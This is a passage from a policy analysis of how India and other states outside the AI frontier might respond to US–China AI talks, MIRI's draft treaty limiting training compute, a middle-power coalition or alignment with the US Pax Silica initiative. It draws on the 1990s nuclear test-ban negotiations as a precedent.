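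Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but Bessent also described it as a rule about "major military actions", which would exclude many decisions. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. On the day of the meeting, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Both governments had promised another session of the dialogue by the end of November, but AsiaOne's account of the trip does not mention one. The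 leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

After two and a half years, the two governments have produced promises about human control and an incident channel, but no limit on training. Progress has been slow even with only two parties. The Straits Times reports that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and in a two-party negotiation one such objection is enough to block an agreement.

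Supporters can reply that Cold War arms control also began modestly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons nine years later. But nine years is a long time in AI. If the computation needed to train a model to a given capability kept falling at the rate it has been, it would fall almost 20,000-fold over that period.

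### A deal or an exchange of methods?

Even people who want Washington and Beijing to talk about AI disagree about the goal. Singer wants a narrow conversation about extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them. He rejects any "chips for safety" trade, in which the United States would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. He thinks a useful exchange has become possible because Chinese laboratories now take the same dangers seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, ran its own tests for extreme risks, and a co-founder of the American company Anthropic said the results were similar to his company's.

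*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) also favours a modest approach, "AI safety in parallel". ITIF's *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025) summarises Daniel Castro's argument that the two countries can do joint research and report incidents without any common laws, much as American and Soviet specialists cooperated on nuclear safety. Former US officials whom Chow interviewed also see talks as a way for Washington to gain some insight into China's progress and weaknesses.

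Others want an agreement that changes how fast companies develop AI. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) urged Trump to strike an "AI deal" with China, arguing that unchecked escalation by either side could undermine global security. Before the September talks, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) called for the two countries to discuss the speed of frontier development.

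The two approaches overlap in their early steps. In MIRI's proposed path to adoption, the United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The new incident channel would fit into that plan. The main dispute is over whether the United States should ever accept limits that would end its lead, and whether there is time for years of confidence-building first.

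The frontier states could exchange testing methods without requiring anything of India or Brazil, though those two countries may not see the results. A lasting limit on training would require a great deal of both, as MIRI's draft treaty shows.

### What the MIRI draft would ask of other states

The draft has fifteen articles. Besides the Executive Council of the United States and China, it creates a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, review research and run inspections. These are the provisions that matter most to a member with no frontier developer:

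| Article | What the member accepts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| I | No work towards superintelligence on its territory; it must assist, or not impede, reasonable measures to stop such work elsewhere | |
| IV | No training above 10^24 FLOP, and no further training of older models above 10^23; approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 | American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom can refuse |
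| V | Within 120 days, every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents goes into a declared facility and onto a register, which the member updates every 90 days | Technical body, which must also approve any transfer of AI chips |
| VI–VII | Monitoring of chip factories, chip sales and chip use; facilities close if nobody can verify what their chips do | Technical body |
| VIII–IX | No prohibited research, and a national agency to enforce the ban | Technical body's research division |
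| X–XI | Short-notice "challenge" inspections, and five days to answer an inquiry about compliance | Executive Council |
| XII | Sanctions, and in the last resort narrow cyber or military action, against anyone trying to build superintelligence | Members act; the Council reviews any use of force |
| XIV | Amendments to the treaty | Executive Council, by consensus |
| XV | Twelve months' notice before leaving, and cooperation with steps to remove any remaining capacity to pursue superintelligence | Technical body and Executive Council |

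For India, the approval rule in Article IV may be harder to accept than the thresholds. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100s. An Indian university that wanted to use slightly more compute would have to submit its code and data, then get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector in its building. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly clash on their border in 2020, and it is hard to imagine an Indian government agreeing to this.

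The Council makes its own decisions by consensus and can veto those of the technical body. It may add members, and Scher and colleagues expect it might include states with significant power or particular influence over AI development. It can also invite states outside the Council to join a debate without a vote. Only Council members fund the regular budget, so ordinary members of the agreement pay nothing towards it.

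The draft would still let members run existing models, develop narrow systems for medicine or industry, and apply for exemptions to train larger ones for uses such as self-driving cars. But it is vague about what the leading states would offer others in return for their consent. Scher and colleagues say that security and access to AI infrastructure could encourage states to join, yet none of the fifteen articles, as MIRI summarises them, obliges the United States or China to supply anyone with chips, money or training. Even the NPT included a promise of cooperation on peaceful technology. A government that accepted the MIRI draft would rely on the goodwill of the two Council members for any compensation.

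The treaty's rules for non-members are much more definite. Only members may own AI chips or factories that could contribute to superintelligence without supervision, and they must keep such equipment from everyone else. Scher and colleagues explain this strictness by noting that India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the NPT and acquired nuclear weapons. They think one superintelligence built by a non-member would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, so they cannot accept even one such failure.

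A definition in Article II makes the military clause more worrying for a holdout. It presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits in Article IV aims at superintelligence. Read with Article XII, it seems to let members treat an Indian attempt to reproduce DeepSeek-R1 as a bid for superintelligence. Members would be expected to exhaust other methods before using force, except in an emergency, and to limit collateral harm. Still, the first version of R1 came out in January 2025, and many people would find it strange if copying it could be grounds for a military strike.

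### Signing or refusing

A state that signs keeps supervised, lawful access to AI chips and gains whatever safety the halt provides. Its representatives help staff the division that decides which research to restrict. It can request a challenge inspection if it suspects an American or Chinese laboratory of cheating. However, the Council approves such inspections by consensus, so under Article III the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities.

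In exchange, the state gives up large training runs and some research for as long as the danger lasts, potentially decades, under rules that two foreign governments can change without its consent. It can leave after a year's notice, but the others may first make sure that it cannot pursue superintelligence, which might leave it with fewer usable chips than it had when it joined.

A state that refuses to join keeps its legal freedom and avoids foreign inspectors. At least at first, it also benefits from the leading states' restraint without accepting limits of its own. But it can no longer buy advanced chips from members, its existing chips will age, and members may impose sanctions if they have credible evidence that it is building superintelligence.

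For a small country that only wants to use AI, signing looks clearly better, provided that the leading states do supply it. India's choice is closer because it may value the option to build its own large models, and it has turned down unequal terms before. The value of that option depends on how much the thresholds would restrict Indian developers. A vote on the Council and an expiry date would remove two of India's strongest objections without allowing anyone to do more AI training.

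### When later joiners matter

How many states an agreement needs depends heavily on where it sets the limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, used efficiently, would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. The times below for larger clusters are scaled from that figure and shown beside their estimates of how easily other states could find such clusters.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Chance that others find the cluster |
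|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Low |
| 1,000 | 12 days | About 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | Just over a day | About 4 months | Good |

Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest training runs in 2025, a holdout would need about 10,000 chips and four months to exceed the limit, and other states would probably notice. The United States, China and the chip suppliers could enforce that cap with few other members. Under the MIRI cap of 10^24 FLOP, a holdout could exceed the limit in less than two weeks with a thousand chips, and other states couldn't be sure of detecting so few. The participation of every country with a medium-sized data centre would then matter. Both estimates are slightly too short, because large clusters lose some efficiency.

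MIRI's draft therefore combines a small founding group with a limit that needs almost universal membership. Its drafters chose a low cap because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they would rather stop too early than too late. But a low cap weakens the case for starting with a few states. More efficient training has the same effect over time, because in a little over four years a cluster a hundredth of the size could produce an equally capable model. A single discovery could bring that date forward. Scher and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved about two years of ordinary progress.

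Data centres abroad can undermine a limit. AsiaOne reports that the American restrictions of November 2026 also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. The US government evidently thinks companies can get around a rule at home by renting machines abroad. A treaty that bound American and Chinese companies would give both a reason to do this. Smuggling also depends on third countries, since chips can pass through a state with weak customs checks without being used there.

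Leaked models are harder to contain because whoever has one can skip most of the training. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many with freely downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. They accept that no treaty could stop people from using these models, so they try to limit how far members can improve them. That limit would not bind a holdout, which could exceed the 10^23 FLOP ceiling in little more than a day with a thousand chips. A stolen copy of a newer model would give it an even better starting point. Controlling new chips would not help much, because the holdout could use the ones it already had.

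States that join later matter far less when an agreement covers the frontier states' own conduct. The United States and China can warn each other of incidents or compare tests before releasing models without anyone else's permission. An agreement to keep nuclear weapons under human control is a partial exception, because India and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons. Other states are also fairly unlikely to undermine a short pause in AI development, provided the frontier states keep their models secure.

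### Can a small treaty grow?

Supporters of the frontier-first view expect their treaty to grow. They argue that a treaty in force can attract members in ways a draft cannot. Once the United States and China had accepted inspections, other governments would have some proof that the leaders were serious. If only members could buy chips, each new member would also leave the remaining outsiders with fewer suppliers and partners. A treaty that had to wait for every important state would give each of them a veto, as the 1996 test ban did.

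The NPT gives this reply some support. It took effect in 1970, after its three sponsors and 40 other states had ratified it, and almost every country eventually joined. But some of the most important members joined late: South Africa in 1991, France and China in 1992, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. By then South Africa had built and dismantled nuclear weapons, and Brazil and Argentina had ended their nuclear rivalry, so the treaty's influence only partly explains why these three joined. India never did. States joined the 1963 test ban faster, but France and China stayed out and kept testing above ground. The states that joined each treaty soonest were mostly those with no plans to do what it banned.

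An AI treaty could offer states a stronger incentive to join, because a modern economy needs advanced chips much more than it needs nuclear reactors. But if cheaper training makes holdouts dangerous within about four years, two decades would be too long to persuade them.

India might even do better by waiting. The founders gain little from its signature at first, so they have little reason to offer it a Council seat. A few years later they would value its consent much more, though India would have gone without new chips in the meantime. To get India to join early, the founders would have to offer it much of what it could get by waiting, at the time when they least need its consent.

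## Two strategies for states outside the frontier: lead a coalition or trade alignment for access

India could act before the United States and China write a treaty for it to sign or reject. It could help start a treaty without them, or it could side with one of them now and bargain for chips and models while the AI race continues.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* explains why countries outside the frontier may be tempted to take a side, and why doing so could end badly. In its model, once AI does most of the work of improving AI, the leading state's advantage keeps growing until it can overpower all the others. Before then, people may lose control of the AI, or a superpower that is falling behind may attack the leader. Middle powers have little chance of catching up and mostly cannot stop the superpowers by themselves. They can still ally with one superpower and hope that it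 wins, which the paper calls "Vassal's Wager". The same researchers have since drafted an alternative, a treaty that middle powers could start on their own.

### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

The plan would work roughly like this:

1. Middle powers sign. The treaty takes effect once its members have at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population, so the first few signatories do not have to confront a superpower alone.
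2. Members restrict AI development at home under a system like Articles IV to IX of the MIRI draft, with a cap on training, a register of chips and a ban on research towards superintelligence.
3. They impose export controls on AI hardware and software, and restrict imports of AI services from non-members.
4. They agree in advance which AI research is too dangerous and what penalty it will bring. Penalties rise from tighter export controls through sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation. All members act at once, so that a superpower's retaliation falls on the whole group.
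5. In extreme cases, members may treat dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.
6. As membership grows, staying out becomes more expensive. Eventually either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the drafters expect the rest to follow.

On one view, diplomacy and trade pressure might be enough if the coalition forms early. But a superpower that believed it was close to winning might accept enormous losses, and then even economic isolation could fail.

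The first step's two conditions, on GDP and population, would give India a strong position because a middle-power coalition would need it from the start, while the founders of a US–China treaty would not. Rich middle powers can meet the GDP condition. *After the Rupture*, by the former NATO secretary general Rasmussen, proposes an alliance of middle-power democracies with around 30 per cent of the world's GDP. But the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have only about 760 million people, or 9 per cent of the world's population. India has 1.45 billion, nearly 18 per cent. Without India, those countries would need roughly all of Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil to reach the population threshold.

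India would also have to give up, from the start, some of the access to AI that its government has spent years asking for. To put pressure on non-members, it would have to restrict their AI services, including American and Chinese ones, which include all the best models. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) considered wider adoption of AI, and its consequences, a more immediate concern for India than a slowdown. One of the drafters accepts that countries with shallow motives would break ranks easily. He thinks the coalition could resist temptation if its leaders believed that even a successful American superintelligence would in effect end their countries' independence, but no emerging power's government has said anything close to that.

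### Indian calls for restraint

Some Indian commentators want India to lead while keeping ties with all sides. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, written just after leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies met in New Delhi, MK (2026) asked India to open talks with the United States, China and other frontier states on a limited agreement to pace AI development. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, with access to training systems and incident reports. Governments would agree on which capabilities trigger more testing or a temporary halt, and would review the agreement on a fixed date.

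MK insists on pairing the pause with wider access to AI, public-interest computing and systems in local languages, because a pause alone "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy". His design answers much of the equity case, because a limit based on what a model can do would bind American and Chinese companies first, and a review date would make it harder for them to turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. But he does not say who would pay for the wider access, or why the leading states would agree to provide it.

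He also relies entirely on persuasion. That is less hopeless than it would have been a year or two ago, since the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, have all supported slowing down, though it is governments that sign treaties. MK concedes that the Modi government has not publicly argued that some technical progress may need to slow.

In Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), Ajay Kumar calls for Indian rules that become stricter as a model's capabilities grow, much as laboratories follow stricter rules for more dangerous pathogens. He also wants India to organise cooperation on verification and information-sharing among countries outside the US–China axis. He does not call for a pause, and thinks neither superpower is likely to slow down alone.

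Others would begin with India's own institutions. Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, call for independent checks on AI systems and tiered rules on access. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (Hindustan Times, 2026) warns that if India waits, others will decide what AI safety means for the developing world. India could do all of this without a treaty, and would need much of it in place before it could inspect anyone else's models.

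### Two treaties made without the leaders

States have more than once adopted a major weapons ban that leading military powers refused to join. The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, notes that both the Ottawa treaty on landmines and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons became possible only after their supporters took them out of the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus.

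The Ottawa treaty began in October 1996, when Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return 14 months later to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. At the final negotiations in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could adopt the text, so no state had a veto. The United States wanted an exception for Korea, failed to get it and stayed out. In December 1997, 122 states signed.

Under the treaty, members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines has almost ended. The treaty also had some influence on the United States, which never joined but restricted its own use of mines for years, although it supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined either, and Russia has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia and had given up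 a weapon that Russia kept, gave notice that they would leave the treaty.

The nuclear prohibition treaty has achieved much less. It has strengthened the legal and moral case against nuclear weapons but has not led to the removal of any warheads. States adopted it at the UN in July 2017 by 122 votes to one, and it took effect in January 2021. Its members may not make, own, host or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and they must help people harmed by nuclear weapons or tests. More than 70 states have joined, including South Africa and Indonesia, but no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has.

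The Ottawa landmine ban succeeded because dozens of its members owned mines or had used them, which meant their own compliance saved lives. Members of the nuclear weapons ban had no such weapons to dismantle, and a coalition of states without frontier AI would be in much the same position.

The middle-power plan tries to get around this with trade restrictions, citing the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. That convention limits trade in certain chemicals with non-members. American chemical companies, afraid of losing foreign sales, urged the US Senate to approve it, which it did in April 1997, days before the convention took effect. But the United States had signed the convention four years earlier and had already decided to destroy its stockpile. Trade pressure helped to move a government that was already largely committed, so the case is weak evidence that such pressure could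 force a superpower to abandon a race it wants to win.

A norm can also restrain states without a treaty in force. The Strategist points out that North Korea is the only country to have tested a nuclear weapon this century, and attributes this to the moral authority of the norm against testing. Shame would be less effective at enforcing a norm against large AI training runs, because a company could violate the norm for months before anyone had evidence.

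### Binding the harmless

Critics of the coalition strategy can say that it would bind only states that pose no threat. If India, Brazil and the Netherlands promised not to build superintelligence, American and Chinese companies could carry on as before.

Under the proposal, the coalition could make it very expensive for the superpowers to carry on. But the firms whose refusal to supply them would hurt most are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. If all four cut off supplies, they could probably delay the superpowers, though both would keep the chips they already had and might build their own supply chains within a handful of years. That delay could help a great deal if governments used it to negotiate. India could not impose it alone, so its leadership would achieve little unless the suppliers followed.

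Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have strong reasons not to join the coalition. They depend on American military support, and Washington could threaten or reward them one at a time before the coalition was large enough to protect them. The proposed penalties for members who defect are very heavy, but they would not affect a state that Washington had already persuaded not to join. GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* quotes Elbridge Colby, a senior US defence official, as arguing in July 2026 that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment. His government would prefer them not to find one, but he has a point about this group, because the states with most of the people and the states with most of the equipment want different things from AI.

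The falling cost of training offers a better answer to the objection. States that pose no threat today may pose one within a few years, and a coalition that had already registered and monitored its own chips would have closed off many of the places where dangerous work could later move. On this view, the coalition would form part of a future worldwide agreement. That agreement would still need the United States and China, and until they joined, the coalition would not make anyone much safer.

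### Choosing a patron

Vassal's Wager succeeds only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a devastating war, and then treats its ally well although nothing forces it to. Suppose a government puts the chances of these four conditions at 60, 80, 80 and 70 per cent respectively, each assuming the earlier ones are met. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 27 per cent.

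These figures are invented, and the calculation is a little unfair to alignment, because a neutral state faces the same risks of war and uncontrolled AI as an aligned one while the race continues. Choosing a patron can affect only who wins and how the winner behaves. Alignment looks like quite a sensible alternative to neutrality if the race continues, but a terrible outcome compared with a world without one, so much depends on whether the coalition could stop the race.

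Forethought proposes that middle powers improve their odds by making themselves useful to the United States. It argues that because nobody knows whether the United States or China would win, the United States needs help and should have to offer something in return. Middle powers should therefore ask for access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and for comparable military access. To make cutting them off harmful to the United States, they should host secure data centres for American companies, use their products widely, invest in them and support US foreign policy. They should also keep an alternative open by being willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if the United States withholds its models and China does not.

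Later, the allies might demand "kill switches", means of destroying American data centres if Washington breaks its word. They should also press for a superintelligence that refuses to help any government crush them. Forethought admits that this is extremely hard, because making that refusal binding would require the United States to give up the ability to retrain or switch off the system, and other countries would have to verify that it had.

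The argument was written for rich democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, and India can follow only part of it. India can offer data centres, a huge number of users and diplomatic support, but it makes no chips that it could redirect. A threat to side with China would also be hard to believe, because Indian and Chinese troops fought in 2020. Indian companies could still adopt freely available Chinese models without any change of alliance.

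### The Indian case for alignment

C. Raja Mohan, a well-known Indian foreign policy columnist, made a version of this case in his December 2023 Indian Express column "Why India cannot afford to repeat its nuclear weapons mistakes with AI", which PWOnlyIAS's *GPAI Summit 2023* (2023) summarises for civil-service candidates. Mohan was glad that India had not carried the disarmament idealism of its nuclear diplomacy into AI. He argued that decades of demanding a timetable for abolishing nuclear weapons had kept the Indian government from thinking clearly about their role, and that keeping the nuclear option open without exercising it had hurt India politically, economically and technologically.

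He wanted India to build quickly on its technology partnership with the United States and give private companies a larger role. He warned against looking for an Indian "third way" in technology. Delhi had almost wasted one opportunity, he wrote, when leaders of the governing Congress party hesitated over the 2005 nuclear deal with Washington because they were afraid of offending Beijing and uneasy about getting close to the Americans. That deal led to India's 2008 exemption from nuclear export rules.

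In *Bhabha, Cold War, nuclear technology, 1955*, Mohan (2026) returned to the subject during the Delhi AI summit. He advised India to build computing power and skills at home, and to work closely with the United States and other advanced economies while staying open to other countries. He thinks only countries with their own capacity can shape international rules, according to *The Bhabha Blueprint* (2026), a reposted version of the column. He therefore sees alignment as a way for India to become strong enough not to need a patron. This is much more attractive than Vassal's Wager, but it assumes that India has time to catch up and that the United States will help.

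Alignment may also change what a country is willing to say. India shifted its emphasis from disarmament to non-proliferation soon after it got the nuclear deal it wanted from Washington. Four months after the deal, its foreign secretary spoke about joining a new global consensus on non-proliferation. *India Abandons Global Nuclear Disarmament* (Bidwai, 2005) argued that the deal had led India to drop its long campaign for disarmament, but Indian diplomats were still asking for non-discriminatory disarmament in 2025. An India that depended on American models might likewise find it awkward to demand limits on the companies that make them.

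### What Pax Silica offers India

India has already moved some way towards Mohan's position. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put India in a second tier of countries that needed a licence to buy advanced chips (Bhandari 2026, *India Signs the Pax Silica*). The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, its supply-chain initiative for AI, without India, but invited India a month later.

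India joined the US-led Pax Silica Initiative in February 2026, after what Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) calls a turbulent year in its relations with Washington. Joseph's *India joins Pax Silica Initiative at India AI Impact Summit 2026* reports that India also signed a bilateral statement, the India–US AI Opportunity Partnership. Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* describes another text under the initiative, on critical technologies and AI supply chains.

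Within about a year, India went from restricted buyer to invited partner without giving up its nuclear weapons, its ties to Russia or its claim to build its own models. Bhandari notes that the Pax Silica declaration aims to give trusted partners access to every layer of AI technology, and that this access carried no licensing requirement when he wrote in March. But he says the details remained to be worked out, and he expects India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States. In June, IANS's *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch* (2026) quoted Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg as saying that India "has the potential to be a comprehensive partner". Helberg was expressing a hope, which gives India no legal recourse if Washington stops the supply.

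By September 2026 Pax Silica had 24 signatories, according to Brookings. They include Japan, South Korea and the European Union, which any middle-power coalition would badly need. China launched a rival, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), in July with 29 founding members. IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) reports that Xi has promised the Chinese-led organisation AI application centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and a weather-forecasting system for 30 countries. Kazakhstan has joined both organisations.

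Other countries may find that harder to do. Brookings describes a draft US State Department letter saying that Pax Silica members cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters, which reported the draft in August, could not determine whether the department would send it. The draft does not mention China, and its wording could cover a group of middle powers with no Chinese involvement.

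### An ally can lose access too

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can cut off an ally's access to AI models. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later Sharma (2026), an Indian defence writer, found it disabled. The US Commerce Department had issued an emergency order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

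India had been a member of Pax Silica for almost four months, but its membership made no difference. Chatham House recognises that alignment can give a country advanced technology quickly and without the cost of developing its own, but leaves a junior partner with few options if the superpower's priorities change.

Supporters of alignment can reply that neutral countries lost the same models on the same day, so the episode is an argument against relying on one supplier, not against having an ally. Washington may at least listen to an ally when deciding which models to restore, and to whom. India could also run freely available models on its own servers, where nobody abroad could switch them off. These would be somewhat less capable than the best American models, but a hospital or tax office could keep working with them.

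This reply is fairly convincing while AI is an ordinary, if very important, product. It weakens as the gap between the best models and the rest starts to matter for military power. An Indian army that had built its defences around an American model could not quickly replace it with an older one, and the US government would know this during any dispute.

### What each strategy takes for granted

| | Leading a coalition | Aligning for access |
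|---|---|---|
| Danger from AI | Grave enough to justify large economic losses now | Moderate, or something the patron can manage |
| Superpowers | Will stop racing if others raise the cost | Will keep racing, and will reward partners they need |
| Autonomy | Worth a high price, because a country cannot buy it back later | Partly worth trading for technology that makes the country stronger |

The choice between these strategies depends most on how dangerous superintelligence would be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) draws on the argument that more power and resources would help an AI achieve almost any goal, so a superintelligent system might seek them whatever its makers intended. If so, friendship with the country that built the system would not protect India. But if the argument is wrong, or superintelligence is decades away, a coalition that cut itself off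 from the best models would have made its members poorer with little benefit.

The superpowers may be more willing to pause than either strategy assumes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question the common belief that a pause must go against a state's own interests. In its analysis, a government that thinks winning the race would probably end in disaster may prefer a moratorium, provided its rival stops too. The paper also cites polling in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. If leaders came to share that view, a coalition might need to apply only modest pressure. President Trump's continued opposition to global rules suggests that the American government does not yet share it.

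A state can combine parts of both strategies. Forethought's own plan has allies demand a pause if they see the United States heading for total dominance, and Brookings advises middle powers to work inside Pax Silica where interests align and alongside it where they need independent capacity. As a member of Pax Silica, India could argue for MK's temporary, inspected pause, and its membership might make Washington more willing to listen. But India could hardly remain a trusted partner if it restricted imports of American AI, as the full middle-power plan would require.

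## Whether one state can stop a treaty: India and the test ban, 1993–1996

On 22 August 1996 India vetoed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in the Conference on Disarmament. Nineteen days later the UN General Assembly adopted the same text by 158 votes to three. The treaty is still not in force, but India is now only one of nine states that must ratify it before it can take effect.

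The test ban is a sound warning against giving many states a veto, and people who want the United States and China to settle an AI agreement first can point to it. But Britain, Russia and China insisted on the rule that gave India a veto over the treaty's entry into force. India had not asked for that veto, and by the end it was trying to get rid of it.

### From Nehru's appeal to the Geneva talks

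Nehru called for a standstill on nuclear testing in 1954, a month after an American thermonuclear test in the Pacific had exposed a Japanese trawler to radiation. *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Mistry, 1998) finds that India supported a ban over the next four decades, with one large qualification. In the 1960s and 1970s, India wanted to exempt explosions for peaceful work such as mining, under international supervision, and it described its own 1974 test as a peaceful explosion.

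The end of the Cold War made a ban possible. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. In August 1993 the Conference on Disarmament told its test-ban committee to negotiate a treaty. That December, India and the United States were among more than 100 sponsors of a General Assembly resolution in favour of one. Talks began in January 1994.

India was then one of the more eager participants. It wanted a permanent ban on every nuclear explosion, however small. Britain and France hoped to keep the right to test warheads for safety, China wanted to allow peaceful explosions, and Russia wanted to allow blasts of up to ten tons. India did not make its consent depend on further disarmament. In September 1994 its ambassador, Satish Chandra, said that the treaty should not wait for every member of the Conference, but that certain "key" countries should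 belong from the start. Any list of key countries would have included India, so Mistry infers that India expected to join.

### India asks for more

India's position hardened after May 1995, when the NPT's members made it permanent without a timetable for disarmament. China tested a weapon within days, and France soon announced that it would resume testing. India argued that the test ban should now commit the nuclear powers to disarmament.

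Arundhati Ghose, Chandra's successor, made two demands in January 1996. India proposed that the treaty take effect only after all its members had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. The United Nations' *DISARMAMENT CONFERENCE HEARS FURTHER CALLS FOR RAPID CONCLUSION OF NUCLEAR TEST-BAN TREATY* (1996) reports that Ghose also wanted a wider ban, with no loophole for developing weapons by "non-explosive" means. These include computer simulation and subcritical tests, in which scientists compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

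The wider ban would have stopped the nuclear powers from using the results of their many earlier tests in simulations. But the only known way to verify a ban on laboratory work was to watch every weapons laboratory around the clock. In 1993 India had asked for an "effective and verifiable" treaty, but by March 1996 it was arguing that the limits of monitoring technology should not narrow the ban.

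The deadline had even less chance of being accepted. Johnson (2009), a researcher who followed the negotiations in Geneva, writes in *Unfinished Business*, a history of them, that India knew the five recognised nuclear powers would never accept one. John Holum, who ran the American arms control agency, said that holding one goal hostage for another was "a sure way to fail at both". Many non-aligned states shared India's aim. In August 1996, 28 of the 30 in the Conference proposed a programme for eliminating nuclear weapons, but they proposed it outside the treaty, and most of them then signed the test ban as it stood.

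### Rival rules for entry into force

A treaty with an easy entry-into-force rule may start without the states that matter most, while a hard rule can let a single government hold it up for decades. Johnson found that the negotiators paid little attention to this choice until the last few months. The equivalent clause of the Chemical Weapons Convention had been agreed at the end of those talks, and they probably expected the same this time.

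| Rule | Who backed it | Who could hold up the treaty alone |
|---|---|---|
| Any 30, 60 or 65 states | Japan (30), Australia and Indonesia (60), India in August 1996 (65) | Nobody |
| 40 states, including the five nuclear powers | Sweden | Any of the five |
| 65 states, including all with nuclear reactors or research programmes | Russia, later also Britain and France | Any state with a reactor or programme |
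| Every member of the Conference | Britain, France and Austria at first | Any member |
| Every member of the Conference and every other state with reactors | China | Any of them |
| The five, plus India, Israel and Pakistan | Britain informally, then Pakistan | Any of the eight |
| 95 per cent of the states on a list | United States, as one option | Nobody, if the list is long |

Several governments proposed combining a list of states that had to ratify the treaty with a way to bring it into force without all of them. The United States suggested that if the treaty was not in force two years after it opened for signature, the states that had ratified could hold a "waiver conference" and start without the rest. All five nuclear powers would still have to ratify first, a condition Mexico called "multi-hostage taking". Australia proposed letting each state that ratified waive the conditions for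 entry into force and bind itself early, as in the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. Critics replied that a test ban needed a common monitoring network, which states could hardly build one by one.

Austria proposed provisional application, which would let the states that had ratified the treaty decide together, two years after the first ratification, to apply all or part of it. American diplomats objected that under provisional application, inspectors would have no legal right to enter a country that did not want them.

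Britain, Russia and China opposed any waiver. They wanted the treaty to bind India, Israel and Pakistan from the first day, because all three had nuclear programmes outside the NPT. In March 1996 the British delegation suggested a formula covering only these three and the five nuclear powers. Many delegations disliked it, some because it gave each of the eight a veto and others because it seemed to recognise three more nuclear powers.

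China, Russia and Britain had different reasons for wanting a strict rule. China did not want India to become a serious military competitor. Johnson suggests that Russia mainly wanted to make sure China joined, and may have thought China would stay out if India did. Britain's ambassador, Michael Weston, explained that a strict rule would reassure Pakistan, which could sign knowing that the treaty would not bind it before it bound India. India, he reasoned, would then hate to be the only one outside the treaty. Pakistan voted for the treaty but would not sign before India did, so the plan failed.

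It is not clear that any of the three would have walked away. A former American official told Johnson of a Russian memo proposing that the five conclude a treaty among themselves, and then open it to others, if the Conference failed. If the official remembered correctly, Russia could have accepted a treaty without India. Mistry records another view, that China was the most insistent and Britain took the blame. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the talks, could not know who was bluffing. He feared that the negotiations would start over if any of the five rejected his draft outright.

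### A list that India could not leave

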